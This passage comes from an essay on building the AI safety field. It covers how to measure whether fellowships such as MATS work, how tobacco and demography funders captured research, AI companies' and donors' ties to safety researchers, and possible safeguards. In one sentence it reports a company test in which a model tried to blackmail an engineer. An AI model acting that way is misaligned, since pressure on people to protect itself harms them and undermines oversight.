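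Zwetsloot has said he hopes that programmes like Horizon's will one day be unnecessary. Free fellows may delay this, because an office that gets a new expert every year at no cost has less reason to create a post. A funder could reduce this problem by paying the whole salary in the first year and asking the host to pay half in the second. House offices would need to find the money and perhaps one of their 18 staff positions, and some would refuse. But those that accepted would already be budgeting for the expert when the fellowship ended, and might keep the post after the fellow left.

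## Measuring whether a programme made a difference

A funder can easily check whether a congressional office kept a post after the fellow left, but it is much harder to find out whether the fellowship changed what the fellow did next. Most programmes report the share of their alumni who work in the field. Selective programmes choose people who were likely to do well anyway, so a high share doesn't show how much the programme helped. To find out, we would need to know how equally promising people did without the programme.

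### Doctors at the National Institutes of Health, 1965 to 1975

Some of the best evidence on research training comes from a government programme. From 1953, the Associate Training Program brought young doctors to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), usually for two years, to do research under its scientists. During the Vietnam War the government drafted most new doctors, and time at NIH counted as military service. About a fifth of eligible graduates applied in 1963, and by some accounts almost 80% did in 1971. Many applicants had no plans to become researchers. Anthony Fauci, who later ran NIH's infectious disease institute, said he went because he had no choice and would otherwise probably have practised medicine in New York.

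*Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) followed 3,075 men who applied between 1965 and 1975 and reached the interview stage. Of these, 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not. Researchers had assumed that the unsuccessful applicants' index cards were destroyed, and the comparison became possible only when an NIH archivist found them in 2015. The study traced the men's careers up to 2017, when the youngest was 65.

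| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend | Estimated effect of attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job in research | 69% | 46% | +17 percentage points |
| First job in academia | 76% | 57% | +11 percentage points |
| Average number of publications | 77.8 | 37.3 | +68% |

The last column is smaller than the raw gap because the men who attended already had better records. To adjust for this, the researchers estimated each man's chance of admission from his medical school, publications and similar facts. They then gave more weight to men whose admission or rejection was unlikely given that estimate. In the simplest version of this method, a rejected applicant with an estimated 80% chance of admission counts as 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 people, because he closely resembles the men who attended. A rejected applicant with a 20% chance counts as 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

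This adjustment cut the estimated effects on research output by 25% to 50%. A count of alumni would have been misleading, because out of every 100 attendees, 69 started in research, but roughly 52 of them would have done so anyway. The study's abstract describes attendees as twice as likely to choose research, which is true of the odds, but the probability rose by about a third, from roughly 52% to 69%.

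#### Could the interviewers have picked the future stars?

The weights can only adjust for facts in the records. If interviewers noticed a talent for research that was not in the records, the true effect is smaller than the estimate. The researchers hoped to avoid this problem by using the draft lottery, which gave men numbers at random, but a man's number did not predict whether he went to NIH.

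Other evidence suggests that the interviewers were partly guessing. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he got in because he had studied literature and his interviewer's wife was a poet. The effect was at least as large among applicants who had published nothing, when interviewers had little evidence to judge them by. In 1979 a Texas medical school had to admit 50 extra students it had rejected after interviews, and they did about as well as their classmates.

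The men who stayed at NIH for three years published 106% more than those who never attended, compared with 49% more for those who stayed two years. This is weaker evidence that the training worked, because NIH may have kept the most promising people for longer.

*Broadening participation* (2026), a more recent study, followed undergraduates in two national science training programmes for 20 years and found that they completed substantially more PhDs than similar students outside the programmes. The researchers matched the students on 11 characteristics but could not rule out other differences between the groups.

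AI safety fellowships probably have smaller effects than the NIH programme did. They usually last about three months instead of two years, and their applicants already want to work in the field. Rejected applicants also have more alternatives, because they can apply to a dozen other fellowships. At NIH, the effect on publications was weaker for men who applied near the end of the war, perhaps because good research training had become available elsewhere.

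### Where AI safety fellows go

When MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, it said that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. By September, MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* gave a figure of 75% for all alumni. Recent fellows have had less time to find a job, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that results got worse.

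MATS has not explained how it arrived at either number. Its most detailed public survey dates from 2024, when 72 alumni of its first four programmes replied, a response rate of 46%. MATS reported that 78% of them were working on alignment. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents worked in the field, to 90%, if all of them did. It is probably nearer the middle of that range, but people whose careers have gone well are usually more willing to answer questions about them. The 78% includes the 29% of respondents who were doing independent research, so only 49% had a job or internship in the field.

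The survey asked alumni what they would have done without MATS, but few people can answer that reliably. Most of those who had published said their work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise, and MATS combined these two very different answers into one figure. A more informative result is that 30% said they would have come without a stipend, since people that keen might well have found another way into the field.

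Christopher Clay avoided the problem of missing replies by using public profiles. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* analysed 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and Tarbell, and found that around 80% were still in AI safety. Clay did the analysis quickly, using AI tools and no formal definition of an AI safety job, and calls the result directional. Because it covers only alumni, it also cannot show how many would have entered the field without a fellowship.

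Clay found that 11.1% of these people took another fellowship afterwards. That can be reasonable for someone who needs six months to change careers instead of three. But two programmes may each count the same person as a success, so a funder who adds up their figures will overestimate how many people the field has gained.

He also roughly estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. Some of them may be speeding up development of the systems that the field worries about. Only one of the 72 people in MATS's main results said they worked on AI capabilities, but two more who said so replied too late to be included. Two of these three were on the Anthropic team that does the first stage of training new models.

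There seems to be no official breakdown of alumni by employer. MATS lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta alongside the UK AI Security Institute without saying how many people went to each. Pivotal, a research fellowship with 129 alumni, also lists employers without giving numbers. A funder who wants more people to oversee AI companies from outside therefore can't tell how many alumni do so and how many work for the companies. Programmes could fix this with a table of employers that lists safety jobs at AI companies separately from other jobs there.

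#### An audit of 17 programmes

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), the evaluator Laura Thomas-Walters checked what 17 AI safety programmes had published about their results. She found that none had published a comparison with people who did not take part, only two gave the response rate for their surveys, and only one gave the full cost of each result. BlueDot Impact said that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months but did not define the term. The audit also included Horizon, and its high retention figures have the same weakness.

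Programmes may know more than they publish. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never made them public. If so, Coefficient may have good reasons for its grants, but nobody else can check or learn from them.

Measurement shows some signs of improvement. ML4Good, which runs short training courses, published its own assessment after reading the audit and promised to try a comparison group. In September, MATS advertised for someone to measure its effects and admitted that its understanding of them was "still more qualitative than it should be" (*Impact Analyst*, 2026).

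### Finding a fair comparison

The cheapest method is to compare applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff. If a programme ranks its applicants and admits the top 60, the 58th is probably about as able as the 63rd, so comparing their later careers can show what the programme added. Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who turned out strongest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average", which suggests that small differences in early scores mean little.

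Most programmes already have the scores, and public profiles show where people work, so a researcher could do this for past applicants without changing the programme. The programme would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis, because they gave their details for a different purpose. Where mentors choose their own fellows, as at MATS, the researcher would have to find the cutoff in each mentor's ranking.

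Some people above the line will turn down their place, and some below it will get in the following year. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019), a study of junior scientists who applied for research grants, uses a standard correction for this. In its simplest form, researchers take the difference in outcomes between everyone just above the line and everyone just below it, whether or not they took part, and divide it by the difference in the share who took part. Suppose 75% of the people just above the line and 60% of those just below it end up in the field. If 85% of those above and 10% of those below took the fellowship, its effect is (75 − 60) ÷ (0.85 − 0.10) = 20 percentage points.

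The grant study also found that rejection can change people. Scientists who narrowly missed a grant were more likely to drop out, but those who stayed went on to do better than those who narrowly won one. Researchers should therefore trace every applicant near the funding cutoff, including those who left the field.

This method measures the effect only on borderline applicants. One person with experience of ML4Good objected that the three best people on a course of 15 may achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither has data to settle the disagreement. Funders can still use the result for borderline applicants when deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, as they often must.

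A programme can benefit even the applicants it rejects, since people may learn to run experiments in order to qualify. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) shows that comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cut-off misses this benefit, because both groups share it.

#### Lotteries and delayed entry

A lottery gives a cleaner answer because chance decides who gets in. The programme can still admit its clear favourites, reject clearly unsuitable applicants, and draw lots only among those it considers equal. Kidd opposes this for MATS. He argues that its mentors are volunteers who will work only with the people they choose, and that AI is moving too fast to accept weaker fellows or wait up to 18 months for results. But some mentors must find it hard to choose between two people for their last place. If they chose by coin toss, they would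 lose very little, and after several rounds MATS would have a useful experiment.

Delayed entry may be easier to accept because nobody loses a place. A programme could accept 80 people, then choose at random which 40 start now and which 40 start in the next round. When the first group finishes, outsiders assess the research skills of both groups. MATS now runs three programmes a year, so the second group might wait only four months. Ash, Chen and Naidu used timing in a similar way when they compared judges who took Manne's course in different years. But once the second group has finished, there is no comparison group that hasn't taken the programme, so this design can measure skills but not careers.

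Evaluations should follow careers beyond the first job. The share of NIH attendees in research fell from 69% in their first jobs to 52% in their last, so an early count would have overstated the long-term share. A sensible plan would check everyone after 18 months, when the results can still influence the next grants, and again after five years. The researchers should publish their definition of success before they look at the data. The people who decide whether a job counts as AI safety should not know which applicants were fellows.

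### What each additional person costs

Funders often compare programmes by cost-effectiveness. Coefficient Giving, for example, judged a group of grants for career advice and fellowships by how many high-impact career changes they could produce for the money. Such estimates depend heavily on the comparison group.

Suppose a fellowship costs $50,000 a person. This is realistic, since MATS's weekly stipend and computing budget come to $39,000 over 12 weeks, before housing and staff. If 80 of 100 fellows later work in the field, each appears to have cost $5 million ÷ 80 = $62,500. But if 60 of 100 applicants who were narrowly rejected also work in the field, the programme added only 20 people, and each cost $5 million ÷ 20 = $250,000.

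The table shows how quickly the cost rises as more near-miss applicants succeed. It also gives the number of people a study would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Near-miss applicants in the field | People added per 100 fellows | Cost of each | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | $125,000 | 20 |
| 60% | 20 | $250,000 | 80 |
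| 70% | 10 | $500,000 | 290 |
| 75% | 5 | $1,000,000 | 1,090 |

The last column comes from the formula n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)², where p is the share of fellows in the field and q is the share of near-miss applicants. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, n is 78, or about 80. If each round has 20 people on each side of the cut who are close enough to compare, a programme would need four rounds to reach 80 per side. Several small programmes could get there sooner by pooling their data.

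Even a study with 80 people in each group would not give a precise cost for each additional person. If it found a gap of 20 percentage points, the 95% range would run from about 6 to 34 points, and the cost could be anywhere from about $150,000 to more than $800,000. A funder would know that the programme probably helped, but not whether it was good value for money.

#### Speed, displaced candidates and founders

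Kidd says that the main goal of MATS is to get talented people into the field quickly, not only to add people who would never have come. The calculation should therefore include the time saved. Suppose the 20 additional people each work in the field for ten years, and the 60 who would have come anyway arrive a year earlier. The programme would add 200 + 60 = 260 years of work, at about $19,000 a year. If only the next five years matter, because AI may do the research after that, it would add 100 + 60 = 160 years at about $31,000 each, and speed would account for over a third of the benefit. But assuming that all 60 save a full year is probably too generous. In MATS's survey, only 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months.

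The programme may also have changed only who got the jobs. If employers would have filled half of the 20 posts with equally good people anyway, the cost of each person added to the field doubles to $500,000. Thomas-Walters suggests asking employers whom they would have hired instead, which none of the 17 programmes appears to have done. The question matters most for oversight jobs in government, where there are few vacancies.

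Founders have the opposite effect because they create jobs for others. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research almost certainly would not exist without MATS. One such organisation could be worth more than dozens of ordinary placements, but founders are too rare for a study of 160 people to measure how many a programme produces.

### When to trust judgement instead

Steven Teles prefers personal judgement to numerical targets for evaluating advocacy in general, not just the conservative legal movement. He and Mark Schmitt made this case in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The article compares two well-funded American campaigns with similar strategies. The campaign for health care reform won in 2010, while the one for limits on carbon emissions never got its bill to the Senate floor. The difference may have been mostly luck, so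 a funder who copied the winners' methods might learn nothing useful.

Political opponents also adapt, so past success is a poor guide to which tactics will work next. Flooding Congress with phone calls worked until everyone did it. Teles and Schmitt therefore advise funders to judge whole organisations rather than score each project, and to employ people who know the politics well. Staff at many conservative foundations, for example, spent much of their time reading what their grantees wrote instead of asking them for statistics.

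In an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles supported measurement that helps an organisation improve but worried that measurement turns into an audit once donors start watching. A programme whose funding depends on the share of its fellows who get safety jobs, for example, would have a reason to admit people who already had offers.

A fellowship that trains a hundred people a year is easier to evaluate than a political campaign, because it repeats much the same treatment and researchers can see where people work afterwards. Teles and Schmitt themselves accept controlled experiments for services such as job training, which most AI safety fellowships resemble. Funders should therefore insist on comparison groups when they decide how many fellowships to pay for. They will have to rely on judgement for a new institute or a campaign for an audit law, because there is only one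 of each and the result may take ten years.

Evaluating government placements requires both a comparison group and informed judgement. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection can show whether fellows stay in public service more often. It is unlikely to show whether one fellow's memo improved a bill, so someone who knows the office and the bill has to judge that.

Judgement can also be biased. Teles and Schmitt warn that leaders with close personal ties rate one another too generously, while rivals for the same money are too harsh. Both biases are likely in a field as close-knit as AI safety. Funders could reduce the problem by writing down, before each large grant, what they expect to see in five years and what would persuade them they were wrong. Someone with no ties to the grantee could then compare those predictions with what happened.

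## Keeping the field independent of those it studies and those who pay

People with no ties to a grantee are hard to find in a field as small as AI safety. AI companies control the most capable models and employ many of the researchers, and a few donors fund most of the others. Either kind of dependence can lead to capture. American tobacco companies funded medical research for more than forty years while disputing the evidence that smoking kills. The foundations that built up demography, the study of human populations, wanted birth rates in poor countries to fall. Most of the scientists in both cases seem to have been honest, but their funders still got much of what they wanted.

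### The tobacco companies' research council, 1954 to 1998

In 1953 an influential paper linked smoking to cancer. The next year the American cigarette companies set up a committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, and promised to pay independent scientists to find out whether the link was real. A public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, ran the committee for its first few years. The firm wrote in a 1954 memo that the purpose at that stage should be "reassurance of the public", as Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* reported in April 1996.

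Grant applicants saw little of this. A board of respected researchers discussed the applications and voted by secret ballot, much as the National Institutes of Health did. The council's scientific director usually followed the board's ranking, and grantees could publish what they found. Past and present board members told Science that the companies had never interfered with their choices, and several took pride in helping young scientists who could not yet win federal grants.

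The money paid for a great deal of sound research. Harmon McAllister, the council's last scientific director, gave the totals when he testified for the tobacco companies in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*. He counted 1,335 grants to about 1,200 scientists, who published at least 6,400 papers. Seven of the scientists won Nobel Prizes. The council spent about $317 million, not counting the projects that lawyers arranged. More than half of the papers also acknowledged money from government agencies or public health bodies, so much of the work would probably have happened without the council.

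#### The lawyers' special projects

According to Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, the industry's lawyers took direct responsibility for many of the council's funding decisions from 1966. They chose "special projects" that did not have to pass the scientific board, helped to design the research and arranged publicity for the results. These projects cost at least $14.6 million between 1972 and 1991. In a 1978 memo, Ernest Pepples, the chief lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, explained that one use of the projects was to find scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry in court or before legislators.

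The tobacco industry's law firms also paid directly for research into possible causes of illness besides smoking, such as stress, genes and low-protein diets. Using lawyers also helped because a company can often keep its dealings with them secret from opponents in court. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, a 1995 analysis of leaked documents, found that lawyers had steered scientists away from particular lines of research, and noted that a company with real doubts about the dangers of smoking would have had no reason to do this.

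#### Influence through the choice of question

The special projects were a small part of the council's spending, and the honest grants were useful to the companies too. Most of these grants had little obvious connection with smoking. A biologist could spend years doing very good research on how a cell becomes cancerous without ever asking whether cigarettes had started the process.

Suppose public agencies pay for 100 studies of lung disease, 20 on each of five possible causes, one of which is smoking. An industry then pays for 150 careful studies of the other four. All 250 studies may be correct, but the share that deals with smoking has fallen from 20% to 8%. A juror who hears about this research could easily conclude that scientists suspect many causes but aren't sure of any.

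The Center for Indoor Air Research, which three tobacco companies founded in 1988, divided its work in much this way. Between 1989 and 1993 it spent $11.2 million on projects reviewed by a scientific board, 70% of which dealt with pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It spent another $4 million on projects approved by tobacco executives. Almost two-thirds of those concerned second-hand smoke, and most measured people's exposure to it rather than its effects on their health. Congressional investigators found fabricated data in one of the centre's studies, but the centre did not need fraud to shift attention to other pollutants.

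The companies also used the scientists' reputations, naming grantees and board members when they defended themselves against lawsuits over smokers' deaths. The health economist Kenneth Warner called this "innocence by association". In 1979 Gary Friedman, an epidemiologist with a council grant, published evidence that smokers had more heart disease than non-smokers. The council issued a press release saying that he had not suggested cause and effect. Two of the council's Nobel laureates had misgivings. Harold Varmus later said he had been uneasy at the time but that his laboratory was deeply in debt, and Baruj Benacerraf came to oppose taking the money at all.

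Science reported that James Glenn, president of the Council for Tobacco Research, told Congress in 1994 that basic research offered the best chance of understanding how diseases develop. Government agencies evidently saw value in such research, since they funded it too. The council also spent nearly $12 million on experiments in which mice breathed cigarette smoke. But the agencies funded research on smoking as well, and they did not use their grantees' names to sell cigarettes. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts that a legal settlement closed the council in 1998 and that a federal judge barred American tobacco companies from recreating it in 2006.

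### Demography and the wish for fewer births

Demography had no hostile industry to fear. Its patrons thought they were preventing poverty and war, and they worked mostly in the open.

In the early 1940s, the leading American demographers did not regard population growth as a problem in itself. Frank Notestein and Kingsley Davis of Princeton thought colonial rule had left poor countries stuck halfway through the normal shift from high to low death and birth rates. In their view, public health measures had reduced deaths, but colonial governments and foreign companies had held back the industry that would lead parents to want fewer children. Notestein and Davis recommended independence and development aid.

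The Rockefeller Foundation made its first grant to Notestein's office in 1944 and immediately became its largest funder. Social scientists connected with the foundation doubted his remedy. Within a few years he had dropped imperialism from his argument and was writing that population growth itself kept countries poor. Merchant (2021), in *American Demographers and Global Population Policy in the Postwar World*, thinks he was probably responding to his new funder. His reasons can't be known for certain, but she plausibly suggests that he still believed development would bring birth rates down and could see that rich Americans would pay for birth control abroad but not for industry.

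In 1952 he and John D. Rockefeller 3rd founded the Population Council, which gave fellowships to 69 students from 21 countries in its first five years. In the 1960s the Ford Foundation paid for population centres at American universities, where up to half the students might come from abroad. Officially the students came to learn how to run censuses and register births, which their countries badly needed. The funders also hoped the graduates would go home and persuade their governments to adopt family planning, and the centres taught them to see their countries' difficulties as population problems.

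#### The Coale–Hoover report

In the mid-1950s Eugene Black, the president of the World Bank, wanted a pamphlet to tell poor countries that rapid population growth would prevent their development. He asked Notestein, who replied that he had no evidence for this. The populations of most rich countries had grown rapidly while they industrialised. Black then arranged for the Bank to pay Notestein's office for a study.

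The demographer Ansley Coale and the economist Edgar Hoover published their study in 1958, using a simulation of India's economy. It assumed that families with fewer children would save more, that these savings would be invested, and that extra people would add too little to production to cover the cost of supporting them. On those assumptions, halving the birth rate made income per person 40% higher after thirty years, a worthwhile gain of about 1.1 percentage points of growth a year. But the study did not show that India would stay poor if births remained high, and Coale later described high fertility as "an impediment if not a total barrier" to development.

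The report soon shaped policy. The Population Council paid for a National Academy of Sciences panel that largely repeated the report's results in 1963. The official who arranged the panel had decided beforehand what it should recommend. President Kennedy then offered help with family planning to any country that asked, and the American aid agency's budget for population control rose from $10 million in 1965 to nearly $125 million in 1972.

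India included family planning in its first five-year plan before the report existed, so American money did not create its policy. But agreement among experts probably made harsh measures easier to defend. Within a year in 1976 and 1977, Indian officials sterilised about eight million people, many of them under pressure.

#### What the field lost and kept

Greenhalgh (1996), in *The Social Construction of Population Science*, traces demography's weakness to its position in universities, where demographers seldom had their own departments. They therefore depended on governments and foundations that wanted to act. They presented their work as pure mathematics to win academic respect, while fitting their theories to their patrons' plans. The field developed excellent methods but little theory, and demographers still assumed that poor countries would follow Europe's path long after most other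 social scientists had given up the idea.

Greenhalgh also counted the articles and research notes in three leading journals from 1988 to 1992, and found that 42% dealt mainly with fertility and closely related subjects. Populations change only through births, deaths and migration, so even a neutral field might give about a third of its attention to births. The 42% is therefore weaker evidence of capture than it looks. Greenhalgh is less critical of demographers than some earlier historians, who accused them of putting their patrons before the truth. She thinks other social sciences faced the same pressures and that demographers had few good alternatives.

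The field also gained data and methods that outlived the campaign. Its patrons helped to spread census-taking and paid for methods of estimating births and deaths from incomplete records. Household surveys that began in the 1970s to measure fertility later also recorded child deaths and nutrition, and health ministries with no interest in population control came to rely on them. The patrons' funding did not determine every opinion in the field. In 1968 Coale argued in print against blaming population growth for pollution, which had risen much faster than the number of people.

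Better data eventually helped demographers and economists correct the central claim. Merchant cites a 1986 review by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, for the finding that population growth's effect on incomes depends on a country's institutions and its place in the world economy. The correction came 28 years after the Coale–Hoover report, when dozens of governments had already acted on it.

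### What AI safety researchers need from the companies

Anyone who wanted to study cigarettes could buy them in a shop. Outsiders can similarly put questions to a released AI model, but they usually need the company's permission to look inside the best models or test them before release. They can examine the inner workings of models whose developers publish the full files, though these are generally less capable than the companies' best. David Krueger, a Montreal professor, told Transformer that work without access to the leading models can feel less relevant. Some company employees, however, report having little more access than academics.

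Company staff have to get permission to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the review process was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who looked for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look, and some researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass review. A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some strategically important papers for six months.

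A few anonymous accounts cannot show how often reviewers stop a safety paper. The companies do publish some embarrassing results, such as Anthropic's 2025 report that its model had tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test. But publication review can influence which questions researchers choose even if reviewers never change a result, and outsiders cannot count the projects that researchers never started.

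#### Company-run fellowships

AI companies have also begun to train newcomers. Anthropic offered its 2026 fellows four months of research with mentors from its own staff. Fellows received $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, which is more than twice what MATS provides for the same two items. They mostly use public tools and openly available models, choose projects that fit Anthropic's research priorities, and aim to publish. Anthropic reported that more than 40% of its first group later joined the company full-time. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a Safety Fellowship to start that September, with a stipend, computing and mentors but no access to the company's internal systems.

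Fellowships run by AI companies are good for young researchers, and the public benefits from the papers, but they are poor preparation for judging the companies that run them. A fellow who spends four months on topics Anthropic has chosen will learn which problems Anthropic prioritises, and will have a reason to please a likely employer. Independent programmes only partly solve this problem. Many MATS mentors work at AI companies, so company staff help set the topics there too. No programme publishes a full breakdown of which employers hire its alumni.

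### Donors and evaluators with ties to AI companies

The largest donors also have ties to the companies. Dustin Moskovitz, whose investment in Anthropic came up in the dispute over Horizon, is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. Jaan Tallinn, who provides most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI. These three funders account for about $1.3 billion, or roughly 70%, of the $1.85 billion projected for 2026 in Manifund's list.

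Personal ties have also been close. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, one of them Dario Amodei, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Both siblings later helped found Anthropic, which Karnofsky joined in 2025.

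Evaluators also have ties to AI companies and funders. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it relies on them for access and free computing. METR grew out of a research group that Paul Christiano founded after he left OpenAI. Transformer reported in 2025 that Christiano had become head of safety at the US government's AI testing body and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

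Donors who promise to give away any profit from an AI company no longer gain personally when the company does well, but the cause they fund still gains. Suppose donors have set aside $10 billion of a company's shares for AI safety. If a strict new law cut the share price by 30%, the field would lose $3 billion, more than all its funders expect to give in 2026. Grantees who support such a law would be arguing for a cut in their own future budgets. The problem will grow if more of the money comes from company staff, such as Anthropic's founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

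There is no good evidence that these holdings have changed a grant. Coefficient supports organisations that favour tighter rules for AI companies, and it is the main funder of Transformer, which published much of this criticism. But the conservative law firms that Michael Horowitz criticised also looked independent until a case threatened someone on the board. AI donors have not yet faced an equally clear test, such as a grantee whose findings might stop a company the donors partly own from releasing a model.

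### Did funders steer researchers into mechanistic interpretability?

Dan Hendrycks has complained that Anthropic's leaders and like-minded grantmakers drove the rush to study models' internal workings. His complaint resembles the criticism of demography's funders. If he is right, a company and its sympathisers influenced what a generation of students worked on without telling them what to find.

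The claim is plausible, since Anthropic's founders included leading interpretability researchers and newcomers tend to study what their mentors study. But interpretability also attracts people for its own sake, and a student can do it on a small model at little expense. Hendrycks is not neutral either, because he promotes a different approach to the same problem. Coefficient's largest open call for technical research in 2025 covered 21 areas, only a few of which involved looking inside models. That was a wider choice than demography's patrons ever offered, though Coefficient, like them, decided which areas to include.

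A fellowship programme could test whether funders and mentors influence which problems fellows consider most important. It could ask applicants to name those problems before they see the list of mentors, then ask again a year later. If most had moved towards their funder's or mentor's favourite subject, they might have done so because they had learned something. If fellows with different mentors had moved in different directions, influence would be the better explanation. Programmes could also reserve a quarter of their places for fellows working on questions proposed by people outside the field.

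### Where the comparison with tobacco fails

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They argued that both industries used research money to look responsible, to influence what scientists studied and to find academics who would be useful to them. At four leading universities, more than half of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. The paper appeared before ChatGPT and dealt mainly with the ethics of AI, so it is now most useful as a history of that period.

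The comparison with tobacco is weakest on what the companies say about their products. Tobacco companies denied that smoking was dangerous, whereas the heads of AI companies have warned that their technology could cause a catastrophe. Transformer describes a different kind of misdirection, in which AI companies argue that the danger is why they, as the responsible ones, must build the technology first. A field under their influence would therefore study catastrophic risks enthusiastically, but it would be more likely to neglect whether anyone should build the next model at all, or whether a company had kept its earlier promises.

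The science is also less settled for AI than it was for tobacco. By the mid-1960s the evidence that cigarettes were harmful was overwhelming, and anyone who still found the question open deserved suspicion. Researchers still disagree in good faith about how dangerous future AI systems will be, so an AI company's grantee who concludes that a risk is small may be right.

Safety researchers also have a good reason to work with the companies. A better training method can make a model safer, and only the model's developer can apply it, whereas no discovery about lung cancer could have made cigarettes safe. Some research also requires inside access. In the auditing experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, for example, only the team without it failed. If the field refused all contact with AI companies, it would keep its independence but lose much of its ability to find or fix problems.

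### Which safeguards would work

The tobacco council and demography offer a rough test of the usual safeguards. The answers in the table are judgements, since nobody tried most of these measures at the time.

| Safeguard | Would it have helped with tobacco? | Would it have helped in demography? |
|---|---|---|
| Access that a company cannot withdraw | Yes, by exposing what the companies knew | Little, since governments held most of the data |
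| A right to publish | Little, since grantees already had one | Little, since nobody seems to have blocked publication |
| Several funders or employers | Partly, since scientists could turn the money down | Little, since the main funders agreed |
| Limits on moving between roles | Little | Somewhat, since Notestein left Princeton to run the Population Council |
| Outsiders choose some of the questions | Yes | Yes |

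Guaranteed access would most help the people who test models. European law already requires the largest online platforms to share data with researchers approved by regulators. A similar rule for AI could let approved evaluators examine a model's internal workings in a secure room at the company, which would limit the risk of theft. The company could then no longer punish a critical report by ending the evaluators' access. This would take up company staff time, and regulators would need to keep the list of approved evaluators open to newcomers.

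Protecting researchers' right to publish is relatively inexpensive. Universities commonly give a company that sponsors research a month or two to check a paper for trade secrets, but do not let it block publication. AI companies could accept the same terms for fellows and outside evaluators. They have a legitimate reason to withhold some details, such as instructions that would help someone make a weapon, and an independent expert could decide those cases. Each company could also publish how many safety papers its staff submitted for review and how many it delayed or stopped.

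A ban on company-funded papers would go too far. In December 1995 two American lung journals stopped considering research funded by the tobacco industry. The editors of the British Medical Journal called this a threat to science, because leaving out some studies would distort the evidence. In AI safety, a ban would remove many of the most informative experiments. Journals would do better to publish company-funded papers with a clear account of who paid, who chose the question and who had to approve the text.

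Having several possible employers or funders protects researchers' independence only if those organizations want different things. Demographers could take money from Rockefeller, Ford or the Population Council, but all three wanted lower birth rates. A researcher whose choices are Anthropic, a nonprofit run by a mentor trained at Anthropic, and a donor with Anthropic shares has a similar problem. Funders could look for partners with other concerns, such as insurers, consumer groups or medical charities.

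Limits on moving between roles are common in auditing. Since 2002, an American audit firm has generally had to wait a year before auditing a company if someone from the firm's audit team became the company's finance chief. AI evaluators could agree not to join a company for a year after testing its models, and to sell any shares in it before testing begins. A ban of several years would do more harm than good. The field is too small to lose everyone with experience inside a company, and able people might refuse evaluation work if it closed off their next job.

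Only the last safeguard in the table deals directly with how research questions are chosen. The Health Effects Institute shows that an industry will sometimes fund research whose questions it doesn't choose. Carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency have shared the institute's costs since 1980, while an independent board decides what to study. When industry groups attacked a Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, the institute reanalysed the data and in 2000 confirmed the main result. AI companies and donors could fund a similar body, with contributions fixed by law so that none of them could stop paying after an unwelcome finding.

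## Handing over the funding without losing the purpose

Most fields depend on donors who eventually leave, and the next funders largely decide which parts of the field survive. Molecular biology was fortunate because the funders who followed the Rockefeller Foundation had far more money and wanted much the same research.

### Molecular biology's richer successors

The Foundation ended its programme in experimental biology in 1951. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the field had advanced so quickly, especially during the war, that government and industry were starting to fund it on a larger scale. Research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) grew from about $4 million in 1947 to more than $100 million in 1957. Warren Weaver planned the exit himself and urged the Foundation to move into agriculture, where plant breeders could use the new biology to reduce hunger.

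Congress wanted cures, but NIH let panels of scientists judge the applications, so basic research continued. Weaver had not arranged this; the war had persuaded Washington that science was worth paying for. *What was/is "Cognitive Science" (CS)?*, a history covering the period, describes how federal agencies and the armed services replaced foundations as the main supporters of basic research. A funder who withdrew from a field today without a similar rise in public spending would leave a funding gap.

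The Foundation prepared its exit from rice biotechnology more deliberately. It built relationships with national agencies that might take over the research, and after 2000 the work continued through an Asian network and national programmes in China, Thailand, India and the Philippines. These governments had their own reason to fund it, because rice was a staple for much of their population.

### Area studies and the security agencies

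Area studies brings together people who study the languages, history and politics of one region. After the Second World War, the United States had interests almost everywhere but few experts on most of the world. The Ford Foundation began paying for fellowships in 1952, and between 1953 and 1966 it gave about $270 million to 34 universities for language and area studies.

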